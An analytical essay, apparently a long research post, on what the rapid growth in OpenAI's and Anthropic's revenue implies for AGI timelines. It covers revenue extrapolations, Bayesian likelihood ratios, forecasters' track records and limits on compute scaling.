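Machine learning accounts for only part of this revenue. Google had billions of searches to put advertisements next to, and would have sold plenty with cruder predictions. But even a modest part of $204 billion is a very large return on a narrow system that predicts clicks very well and can't write an email.

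Google spent some of its advertising profits on research that contributed to today's language models, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design most of them use. Advertising revenue helped pay for progress in general AI, but it didn't measure that progress.

### Karpathy looks for the iPhone in GDP

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that he had tried to find AI in GDP, then looked for computers and mobile phones, and "You can't find them in GDP". The early iPhone lacked many features people now associate with it, including the App Store. By the time the improvements had arrived and spread, their effects had blended into the same steady growth as everything else. He expected AI to follow this pattern and the growth rate to stay at around 2%.

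He was right about phones but only partly right about computers, because productivity clearly grew faster from 1996 to 2004, even though the burst looks small on a chart that covers a century.

Dwarkesh Patel objected that AGI would be "labor itself". He said it would be more like adding billions of workers, some of whom could invent further technologies, than like an iPhone, which makes a worker somewhat more productive. He also pointed out that growth had sped up before, from perhaps 0.2% a year to 2%. Karpathy answered that computers also do labour. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand, and he argued that machines took over that work without changing the pace of growth. He was willing to be convinced either way.

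Earlier technology booms are a limited guide to AI. When a machine takes over one kind of work, people move to the work it can't do, and that remaining work limits how fast the economy can grow. This has happened with every technology so far, but it would stop if a machine could do all the remaining work too. Whether AI will soon be able to do that is the question about AGI. The history can therefore show that a boom is compatible with AI that automates only some tasks, but not that AI will always be limited to some tasks.

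On the podcast, Karpathy had called coding agents' output "slop" and said he preferred autocomplete for most work, but by December 2025 he had changed his mind. By February 2026 he thought that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). In March he said he hadn't written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). But he also warned that the models make wrong assumptions and keep building on them, and sometimes write 1,000 lines where 100 would do (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*).

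He also tried using agents for AI research. In March he left one running for about two days to improve a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 helped. Two months later he joined Anthropic, where his job was to use Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

Karpathy now has a much higher opinion of what the best AI systems can do, but that is not a new forecast of economic growth, and it does not retract what he said about GDP. In October 2026 he still described AI as having spread unevenly. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as saying that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift", while a few experience "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He estimated that about 6 billion people had barely used a language model and that about 20 million used the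 best ones professionally for programming and mathematics. Someone could accept these estimates and still expect AI to spread as slowly as computers did.

### Is AI already too big for the comparison?

Josh You, co-author of the Epoch AI revenue series, argued in May 2026 that the comparison with the internet and smartphones was already out of date. Commenting on Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had tripled its revenue in one quarter, a pace that would multiply it by about 80 in a year. Companies that already earn several billion dollars rarely even double their revenue in a year.

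He expected this pace to slow within months. Even so, he thought it ruled out language models being just another advance like the internet or smartphones. He said those had led to about $1 trillion a year in revenue for the leading companies, and he predicted that language models would be much bigger unless something like a catastrophe or a worldwide ban stopped them.

His $1 trillion is a reasonable round number, though the total depends on which companies are included. Apple, Alphabet and Meta had combined revenue of about $906 billion in 2024. Adding Amazon raises the total to more than $1.5 trillion, but much of Amazon's revenue comes from selling goods that people would otherwise buy in shops.

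OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $105 billion in August, about a tenth of You's benchmark, so he was making a forecast, and the evidence hasn't yet ruled anything out. Growth slowed, as he expected. Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of a little under fourfold a year.

Fourfold growth is still extraordinary. An analysis of fast-growing software companies, quoted by You, found that their growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. Suppose Anthropic's revenue is growing 270% a year from $81 billion, and its growth rate halves at every doubling. The rate would be 135% at $162 billion, about 68% at $324 billion and about 34% at $648 billion. Anthropic's revenue alone would pass $1 trillion in about five years. If the growth rate fell by only a third each time, it would take about three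 years.

Most of the software companies in that analysis were tiny by comparison, with revenue starting at around $50 million, so the rule may not hold for a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars from its customers. Rivals could also force prices down. But You's forecast doesn't depend on growth continuing indefinitely at the fastest quarter's rate. An AI industry larger than the smartphone industry seems quite likely.

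Such an industry could still be incremental in the narrow sense. World output is about $118 trillion a year, so $3 trillion in AI revenue would be about 2.5% of it. Some of that revenue would replace spending on other software and services. The benefits to customers could be much larger than the revenue, but they could arrive over several decades and blend into ordinary growth, as Karpathy expects.

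You's argument provides even less evidence about generality. Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter, asked whether narrow AI couldn't also make a lot of money, and the advertising business shows that it can. You himself said that Anthropic's growth was "strongly suggestive" of transformative AI but didn't prove it was imminent.

### Can a product improve itself?

AI can help with AI research, whereas smartphones never designed better smartphones. In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* used this difference to argue for much shorter timelines than the decade or two he had given a year earlier. He now thinks AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that these systems will then produce AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

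Earlier technologies did help to improve themselves to some extent. Steam engines pumped water out of mines that produced coal for steam engines, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. On the podcast, Karpathy counted compilers, search engines and code editors as earlier steps in the same process, because AI researchers used them to work faster.

People did the research in all the earlier booms. A faster computer could simulate a chip in an hour instead of a day, but an engineer still had to think of the next design. If AI could do that thinking too, research would no longer have to wait for people, and none of the earlier technologies would be a good precedent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June 2026 that the company hadn't reached that point, although its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

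Removing people from the process might not remove every delay. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that shortages of computing power and real-world data will slow the process, but acknowledges that this could be wrong. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli argues that faster AI research is evidence that AI research can be automated, but not that the resulting AI researchers could quickly master everything else, because they might still need data that is slow to collect in other fields.

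So self-improvement is a better reason than revenue to think AI could break the historical pattern. AI that does only part of people's work could bring in several trillion dollars in revenue, whereas AI that took over its own research could become more general without people developing each new ability. Whether AI can take over that research depends on what it does inside the laboratories, which we can learn little about from sales figures.

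Even a sharp acceleration in AI capabilities might speed up economic growth only modestly. The economists Moll and Imas (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% more reasonable. That is at least twice the 2% Karpathy expects, and if growth stayed that high, AI would no longer count as incremental.

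## How far should revenue growth shift an AGI forecast?

The most direct way to predict an AGI date from revenue is to extend the revenue curve until it reaches a level that only AGI could explain. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project did this in 2026. The nonprofit is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within a year.

### Extending the curve to $10 trillion

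Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, reaching roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen supposes that this growth might continue, and claims that the leading AI company will have annual revenue between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrives. If the trend holds, Anthropic will reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so by his reasoning AGI should arrive between those dates.

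Larsen chose $100 billion as the lower limit because he thought AGI was unlikely during 2026. The upper limit of $10 trillion is between 8% and 9% of the world's annual output. He reasons that if one company earned that much, the whole AI industry would probably be earning 50% to 100% of what the world produces today, which it could hardly do without AGI.

Larsen defines AGI as AI whose loss would slow a company's AI research more than losing its people would. This is less demanding than the usual definition, since a system could meet it by being excellent at research even if it were mediocre at everything else. He thinks the argument works for any reasonable definition.

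He likes revenue as a yardstick because nobody knows what benchmark score, or what amount of training computation, would amount to AGI. Revenue at least measures something AI does in the world. He was much less confident that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, and thought growth would probably slow. The table starts from $10 billion at the end of 2025 and shows how much the growth rate matters.

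| Growth per year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Threefold | Early 2028 | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |
| Twofold | Spring 2029 | Summer 2032 | End of 2035 |

Anthropic is so far ahead of Larsen's trend. Its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, compared with the roughly $68 billion it would have reached by growing from $10 billion at a tenfold annual rate. But much of that growth came early in the year, and since May the pace has been a little under fourfold a year. Starting from October's figure, Anthropic would reach $10 trillion in spring 2030 if it grew fourfold a year, in early 2031 if it grew threefold, and in autumn 2033 if it grew twofold.

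Those dates still assume growth never slows further. Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in the late 2030s if its growth rate fell by a third each time revenue doubled, which is the milder of the slowdowns Josh You cited for software companies. If the rate fell by half each time, revenue wouldn't reach that level until the second half of the century.

The date also depends on the choice of company. OpenAI tripled its revenue in the year to August 2026, and if it kept tripling it would reach $10 trillion in 2031. In a similar calculation for the whole industry, You and Bye find that AI revenue would match the current world economy after about six years of tripling. They use this calculation, which they call very naive, to show that within six years either the growth has to slow or AI will have reshaped the whole economy. They don't offer it as a forecast.

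Limited computing power makes two more years of tenfold revenue growth hard to believe. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic will end 2026 with a little over 5 gigawatts. If it tripled that in 2027 and again in 2028, it would have about 45 gigawatts. To earn the $10 trillion that tenfold growth implies, it would then need about $220 billion in revenue per gigawatt, even if it set no machines aside for research. That is more than twice what Dwarkesh Patel guessed a gigawatt of AI office workers would earn at human wages.

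### Does the forecast assume AGI?

If Anthropic can earn $10 trillion in 2028 only by building AGI, then anyone who forecasts $10 trillion has already forecast AGI. The argument from the revenue trend is therefore circular and can't persuade anyone who didn't already expect AGI by 2028.

Moderna, the vaccine maker, is a useful comparison. Its annualized revenue rose from under $8 billion to over $17 billion in one quarter of 2021. Eight more quarters of growth at that rate would have taken it past $10 trillion, which the world might conceivably have paid in a pandemic far worse than Covid. It would have been silly to predict such a pandemic from Moderna's revenue. The sensible prediction was that sales would stop growing, and Moderna's annual revenue fell from about $19 billion in 2022 to about $3 billion in 2024.

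The objection is easy to state in probabilities. Let A be the arrival of AGI by the end of 2028, and let B be an AI company earning $10 trillion a year by then. If B can't happen without A, then

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and B can't be more likely than A. Someone who gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 5% chance must give the $10 trillion at most 5%. They should probably give it much less, since a company could build AGI and still need years to sell that much of it. Showing this person where the trend line goes won't help, because they already expect it to bend before it gets there.

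Larsen's defenders can reply that a vaccine does one job, whereas AI could in principle do any work that people do, so AI revenue has no obvious ceiling. That is a good reason not to dismiss the trend. But it is a claim about what AI could become, and its truth doesn't depend on how much Anthropic earns.

Another reply is to drop the word AGI and argue that if Anthropic keeps growing as it has, Claude will be doing a large part of the world's work within a few years. This argument is not circular, but as an ordinary extrapolation it is only as good as the reasons for expecting the growth to continue.

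A narrower version of the argument concerns how fast revenue grows. AI only somewhat better than today's might eventually earn $10 trillion a year. The world spends enormous sums on engineering, medical and legal advice, and AI companies might capture a good part of that if they had ten or more years to build products and customers had time to reorganise around them. There would not be enough time for this by 2029, so if revenue reached $10 trillion by then, the models would have to be able to step into existing jobs much as a new employee does.

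This seems right about what such revenue would mean if it appeared, but it gives no reason to expect that it will. It also strengthens the circularity objection, because the more certain it is that $10 trillion by 2029 requires AGI, the more someone who doubts AGI is near should doubt that revenue will reach that level.

Extrapolation works better for smaller amounts. Anthropic could very probably pass $100 billion a year in revenue with models much like today's, because more firms are adopting them. A forecaster can predict that from the trend without assuming any breakthrough, so passing $100 billion would be little evidence about AGI. Revenue of several trillion dollars within a few years would be strong evidence, but nobody can forecast it from the trend without already having a view about AGI.

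### Who has the burden of proof?

Schubert makes a more modest claim than Larsen does. He says that for years sceptics could dismiss short timelines as speculation, and the forecasts of the time gave them some reason to. He cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors*, which compared the computation used to train AI with estimates of the computation done by the human brain. Its median date for transformative AI was around 2052, but the date moved by decades depending on whether one compared training an AI with a human lifetime of learning or with the whole of evolution.

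Arguing from revenue requires much less theory. People pay more for AI every year, and Schubert thinks daily users are unlikely to be wrong about whether it helps them. Very long timelines would require this growth to slow dramatically. He accepts that new technical obstacles or political intervention, for instance, might slow it that much, but thinks the burden of proof is now on people who expect this.

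Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on Schubert's essay, argued that nobody should extrapolate a trend without knowing what causes it, and called doing so "mysticism". An accelerating car will not eventually exceed the speed of light, and nobody concluded from Tesla's years of very fast sales growth that it would take over the world economy. Whether AI revenue keeps growing depends on what happens to the technology, which is what the two sides were arguing about.

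Bouchard also compares revenue charts to share price charts, which nobody can reliably use to predict next year's prices. This comparison is weaker. A share price already reflects what investors know, so its past rises barely help predict its next move. Revenue is more persistent, because most customers who paid for Claude this month will pay again next month.

The history of fast-growing companies gives sceptics some of the evidence Schubert asks for. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looks for American companies in the past fifty years that grew as fast as OpenAI. Four went from less than $1 billion in annual revenue to more than $10 billion within three years: Moderna, Uber, Google and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Of these, only Google later reached $100 billion.

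The next tenfold rise, from about $10 billion to $100 billion, has always taken longer. Among US companies, Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight years, Walmart nine and Google ten. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took five. Epoch AI's search may have missed some cases, because it had no complete database of company revenues and relied on AI chatbots with manual spot checks.

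Very fast growth has often ended abruptly too. Zoom's revenue doubled in one quarter of 2020, and two years later it was growing about 7% a year. Revenue at the drug company Gilead rose from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 because of a new hepatitis C treatment, and Cheniere's rose from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices soared. Both companies' revenue levelled off and then fell over the following two years.

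Each of these companies had a single windfall. The pandemic made people buy vaccines and video calls, and Gilead's drug cured the patients who took it, so they didn't need to buy it again. Anthropic has had no such windfall. It grew largely because its models improved and customers found new uses for them, and both might continue. Nvidia is a better precedent, since it more than doubled its revenue two years running from a base of about $28 billion. But its growth came from selling chips to the AI industry, so it is hardly independent evidence about how AI booms end.

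Revenue has kept growing because the models have kept improving and each improvement has opened new markets, which answers Bouchard's demand for a cause. Most companies don't repeatedly transform their product after it first succeeds. But forecasting revenue on this basis requires first forecasting how much the models will improve.

The historical record may also soon become a less reliable guide. In late 2025, Epoch AI thought OpenAI would probably miss its target of $100 billion in revenue for 2028, because Epoch had found no company that had grown so fast from such a high level. Anthropic has since booked $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. With only modest growth from October's run rate, it would book $100 billion in 2027, up from less than $5 billion in 2025. That would make its growth the most unusual on record. A forecaster should then trust comparisons with ordinary companies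 less, but the growth still wouldn't show whether Anthropic was close to AGI.

A forecaster can give each possibility a probability and then ask how far the revenue should change those probabilities, without deciding which side bears the burden of proof. That burden is useful in court, where a judge has to decide one way or the other.

### A worked example

Suppose that before the boom someone considered three hypotheses. "Bubble" means demand for AI is mostly fake, "distant" means AI is useful but AGI is decades away, and "near" means AGI is a few years away. The first row of the table gives the starting probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

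The person then sees AI revenue grow as it has. This growth would be very surprising if the demand were fake, so say it had a 2% chance under "bubble". How far the AGI forecast should shift also depends on how likely the growth was under the other two hypotheses.

| | Bubble | Distant | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After, if the boom had a 50% chance under both "distant" and "near" | 2% | 70% | 28% |
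| After, if it had a 25% chance under "distant" and 50% under "near" | 3% | 54% | 43% |

Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the boom under that hypothesis gives 0.006 for "bubble", 0.25 for "distant" and 0.10 for "near", which add up to 0.356. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities in the second row.

In this case, "near" rises from 20% to 28% only because "bubble" has become much less likely and the probability it lost is shared out. "Distant" rises in the same proportion, from 50% to 70%, so the odds of "near" against "distant" stay at 2 to 5. Someone who says "AI isn't a bubble, so AGI must be close" overlooks the larger increase in "distant".

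In the last row the boom was twice as likely under "near" as under "distant", and "near" more than doubles to 43%. The general rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the boom if AGI is near ÷ chance of the boom if AGI is distant)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which was 1 in the second row and 2 in the last. People who disagree about what the boom shows are disagreeing about the value of this ratio.

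One could even argue for a ratio below 1, since a company close to AGI might earn less by holding back its best models. If the boom had a 25% chance under "near" and a 50% chance under "distant", the probability of "near" would fall to 16%.

The same revenue can give people opposite impressions. A comment at Second Thoughts, a website about AI, describes the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as crazily high for such a young technology but also crazily low for what the models seem able to do. The first comparison suggests that AI is on an unusual path, while the second suggests that the models lack something important.

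The ratio also depends on what the person already knows. Someone who has followed benchmark scores has probably already raised their estimate of "near" because the models are improving. Part of the revenue growth comes from those same improvements, so counting it in full would count some of the evidence twice. For that person, the ratio is how much more likely the revenue growth was under "near", given the benchmark scores.

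The ratio can also change as revenue grows. An industry earning $10 billion a year is easily compatible with both hypotheses. An industry earning $10 trillion by 2029 would be nearly impossible if AGI were decades away, so the ratio would be enormous. It is better to use Larsen's upper limit this way, to identify which future revenue figures should change a sceptic's mind without claiming that the trend will produce them.

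### What did forecasters expect?

One way to estimate the ratio is to look at what people predicted before the boom. If those who thought AGI was near had expected much more revenue than those who thought it was distant, the boom would count in favour of short timelines.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question, described in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, asked them to forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

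An outdated starting point explains part of the error. The survey gave respondents revenue figures that added up to $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's figure was from August 2024, and the actual total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the starting figure by two or three. Tripling the correct figure would still have given too low a forecast, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

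The survey included few real sceptics. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 AI could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI found that respondents with longer timelines did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily have been chance. The comparison covers all the survey's questions together, so it doesn't show which group came closer on revenue.

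Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Metaculus asked its users the same question in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), though only seven answered. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. The *AI 2027* scenario included revenue figures for a fictional leading company, which AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares with OpenAI's. People who were simply following the industry, such as the analysts at SiliconANGLE (2026), also made forecasts for 2026.

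| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Metaculus | Same | $15.7 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cotra | Same | $17 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company, 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion by end of October |
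| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | $110 billion | Already passed |
| SiliconANGLE | Anthropic's total revenue for 2026 | $15–20 billion | $33.3 billion in nine months |

The companies' own forecasts were also too low. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic expected revenue to grow fourfold at most in 2026 and that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth. Anthropic's revenue run rate had grown ninefold by the end of October.

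Almost everyone underestimated revenue, including people who thought AGI was close, but the likelihood ratio can still differ from 1. If people with short timelines had given revenue this high a 10% chance and people with long timelines had given it 5%, both groups would have been surprised, but the ratio would be 2. Calculating the actual ratio requires each group's full probability distribution for revenue, and a median gives only the middle of it.

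It is more telling that revenue beat expectations while other measures of AI progress did not. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were roughly right about most of the benchmarks. Cotra overestimated nearly all of them and badly underestimated revenue. The AI Futures Project found that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was slightly ahead of *AI 2027*, while progress across all the project's measures ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project's staff lengthened their timelines that year.

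If the models improved about as much as expected but sales grew much more than expected, then the forecasters mainly underestimated how much money a given level of capability would bring in. That is a reason to think today's AI is more valuable than they had supposed, and a weaker reason to think AGI is closer. A believer in short timelines could answer that benchmarks miss a lot of what makes a model useful, and that customers noticed improvements the benchmarks didn't measure. Epoch AI leans toward this view, and suggests that AI may be even more important than its forecasters thought.

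People can forecast high AI revenue without expecting AGI immediately. Cotra's median forecast of $110 billion for December 2026 implied that revenue would more than triple in a year, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed $300 billion. Yet she gave only a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet their revenue goals for the year. He expected spending on data centres to keep growing because the companies building them were struggling to fill existing orders, a reason unrelated to AGI.

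In the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), AI Futures Project staff calculated that existing revenue trends would put Anthropic at $100 billion and OpenAI at $60 billion by the end of 2026. They hesitated to predict this, partly because they found it hard to imagine Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. By August, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by a wide margin.

A new edition of the survey, announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, will allow a better test. It again included a question about revenue, and it closed on 25 January 2026, before Anthropic tripled its revenue in the first quarter. Once the December figures are out, comparing the revenue forecasts of people with short and long timelines would give a direct estimate of the ratio, if enough people with long timelines took part.

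### Connecting revenue to capability

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model now uses revenue by linking it to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the model forecasts separately. Larsen instead extrapolates revenue itself over time.

The milestone it forecasts is what the project calls the Automated Coder, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. This is well short of AGI. The project's forecasters found that the leading company's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or

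revenue = current revenue × 10^(ECI points gained ÷ 15)

One input to the model is a guess about how much the leading company will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives. The formula converts this guess into an ECI score, and the rest of the model estimates when AI will reach that score.

Suppose the leading company's revenue is $100 billion today and the guess for the milestone is $1 trillion. Revenue would have to grow tenfold, which requires the index to rise 15 points. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the milestone would be a year away. If a shortage of data centres slowed the index to 10 points a year, the milestone would be 18 months away. Simply extending the revenue curve can't account for such a slowdown, or for AI speeding up its own development.

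The forecasters don't expect tenfold growth to last, and their median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. If revenue grows sixfold for every 15 index points, going from $100 billion to $1 trillion takes about 19 points, or a little over 15 months at the current pace. If the right figure were $3 trillion rather than the guessed $1 trillion, it would take about 28 points, or nearly two years. A threefold error in the guess therefore moves the date by well under a year, as long as the relationship between revenue and the index holds.

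That relationship is the weak part. The formula attributes all revenue growth to better models, but companies have also earned more by using a larger share of their computers to serve customers and by raising their margins. They can't do either indefinitely. Even without these complications, nobody knows whether revenue has to rise by the same multiple for every 15 points.

In 2026, for example, revenue growth sped up while the index kept rising at roughly the same speed, so each point on the index corresponded to more new revenue than it had the year before. The formula would have forecast far too little revenue if fitted to 2025 alone, and may forecast too much if fitted to early 2026.

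The forecasters therefore give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Uplift is harder to measure than revenue, and people disagree about how large it is now. But it concerns programming directly, and the forecasters have a clearer idea of how large it would have to be for AI to replace the programmers. A company could earn $1 trillion from customer service and medical advice and still need its own engineers.

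They also make an estimate from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that revenue, uplift and time horizons gave him almost the same date for the Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the numbers for all three himself. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing numbers, but admit they may have unconsciously chosen ones that confirmed what they already believed.

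## Can revenue and falling costs bring AGI closer?

AI revenue could bring AGI closer even if it is weak evidence of how close AGI is, because companies can spend it on computers and research. Similarly, a charity that raises a billion dollars for vaccine research hasn't shown that a vaccine is close, but the money may well produce one sooner. The dispute is then about how much sooner AGI would arrive.

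### From sales to better models

You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the computing power produces better AI. As Wiblin points out, a company that charges more for its models than they cost to run can spend the difference on research and training. It can also show its sales to investors and lenders, who may put up far more money than the sales brought in. The company then orders chips and data centres, trains a larger model on them, and sells that model.

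The training run itself is now fairly easy to pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that computing for the largest current runs costs about $500 million and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so even a $10 billion run would cost less than two months of its revenue.

Data centres cost much more. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of capacity costs roughly $50 billion to build, including chips. At that price, OpenAI and Anthropic could build about 2 gigawatts a year if they spent all their revenue on it, based on their combined August run rate of $105 billion. Wiblin thinks the industry is spending roughly $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which would build about 12 gigawatts. Most of that money therefore has to come from other sources, such as the profits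 of Google and Microsoft.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that uncertainty about returns keeps investors from paying for a computer hundreds of times larger all at once, though in theory they could. Instead, they invest a bit more, see how the resulting products sell, and take the next step if sales are strong. If sales disappointed, OpenAI would probably have to scale back its deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which Epoch AI values at about $1.3 trillion over the next decade.

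The boom should change the forecasts of people who expected the money for more computing power to run out. A forecaster who already assumed that computing power would keep growing fast has no reason to shorten their timeline when revenue makes that growth affordable.

### Why money can't buy unlimited chips

The cost of a given amount of computing power has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade. But the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Wiblin. A company that increased its H100 rental budget by 50% over that period could rent no more of them than before.

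Supply is slow to respond because the machines that print advanced chips are extraordinarily complex, and Wiblin says the number in operation grows by only 20% a year. Computing power can grow faster because each new generation of chips can do more computation per chip. For example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continues, the world's total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate, down from the tripling that Wiblin reports.

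The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing even faster, at about 5 times a year. That is possible only if each run uses a larger share of the world's chips or lasts longer, and neither can continue forever. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers will probably reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would drop from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster. So growth in training computation may well slow even if the boom continues.

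### Effective compute

Developers also find ways to get more out of each computation, such as better training methods and better-chosen data. Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress:

effective compute = training computation × algorithmic efficiency

If algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the computation. Suppose computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows fifteenfold a year and takes about 2.6 years to grow a thousandfold, because 15^2.6 is roughly 1,000.

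If weak revenue instead makes investors cut back, and computation grows only by a factor of 1.5 a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year. The same thousandfold gain then takes about 4.6 years.

| Yearly growth in training computation | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 2.6 years |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 3.4 years |
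| 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 10 years |

Continued investment saves two years in this example, or a little over one year if the supply of chips limits growth to 2.5 times. Nobody knows whether a thousand times today's effective compute would be enough for AGI, or a million times, or whether current methods would fail with any amount. If AGI needed a million times, every duration in the table would double.

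The last row allows for the possibility that algorithms also improve more slowly when computers are scarce, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make this assumption in a model of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on the computation spent on experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find. They derive that

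growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research computation

Research computation here covers training and experiments but not serving customers. If it takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon. In the table, growth in research computation slows from 5x to 1.5x a year, which makes its doubling time about four times as long. Lengthening the doubling time for algorithms by the same factor slows their progress from 3x to 1.3x a year.

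Whitfill and his co-authors tested part of this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used different amounts of computation but nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with computation roughly as the theory predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive, since they had only two families to compare.

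They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. These dates are probably too late, because the calculation started from a horizon that doubled every seven months, and Wiblin now puts the doubling time at four months. OpenAI also made its projections before the jump in revenue in 2026.

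The size of the delay depends on the model's assumption that computing power, rather than researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out AI researchers improving algorithms ever faster on the same machines. Progress may also be less closely tied to computing power than the model assumes, since METR found that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration.

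### Will progress slow around 2030?

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that AI will either reach something like AGI by around 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. He reasoned that progress depends on inputs that have been growing at unsustainable rates.

He expected companies to be able to afford a $10 billion training run by 2028. Another tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and the one after that trillions. He estimated that AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need at least 40%. Chip factories could make five times as many AI chips fairly comfortably, partly by making fewer phone chips, but fifty times as many would be very hard. The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees to 3,000 in four years, and the field can't keep growing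 like that for long.

Todd therefore expected growth in computing power to slow between 2028 and 2032, and algorithmic progress to slow with it. He thought AGI was most likely to arrive while these inputs were growing fastest, so after the slowdown it could still arrive, but with a lower chance in any given year. He considered transformative effects by around 2030 and a slowdown about equally likely, though he admitted that his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

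He thought progress might stall if AI never earned enough to justify training runs above $10 billion. The boom has made that shortfall much less likely. But revenue is only one of several limits, and computation is growing so fast that a larger budget would soon be used up.

Suppose companies can eventually spend ten times as much on training as Todd expected. If the computation used in the largest run grows fivefold each year and its price falls 30% a year, the cost of that run rises 3.5-fold each year, so the extra money sustains this growth for less than two years. If computation grows only 2.5-fold each year, the money lasts about four years, but progress is slower throughout. If the price doesn't fall, the money runs out sooner in both cases.

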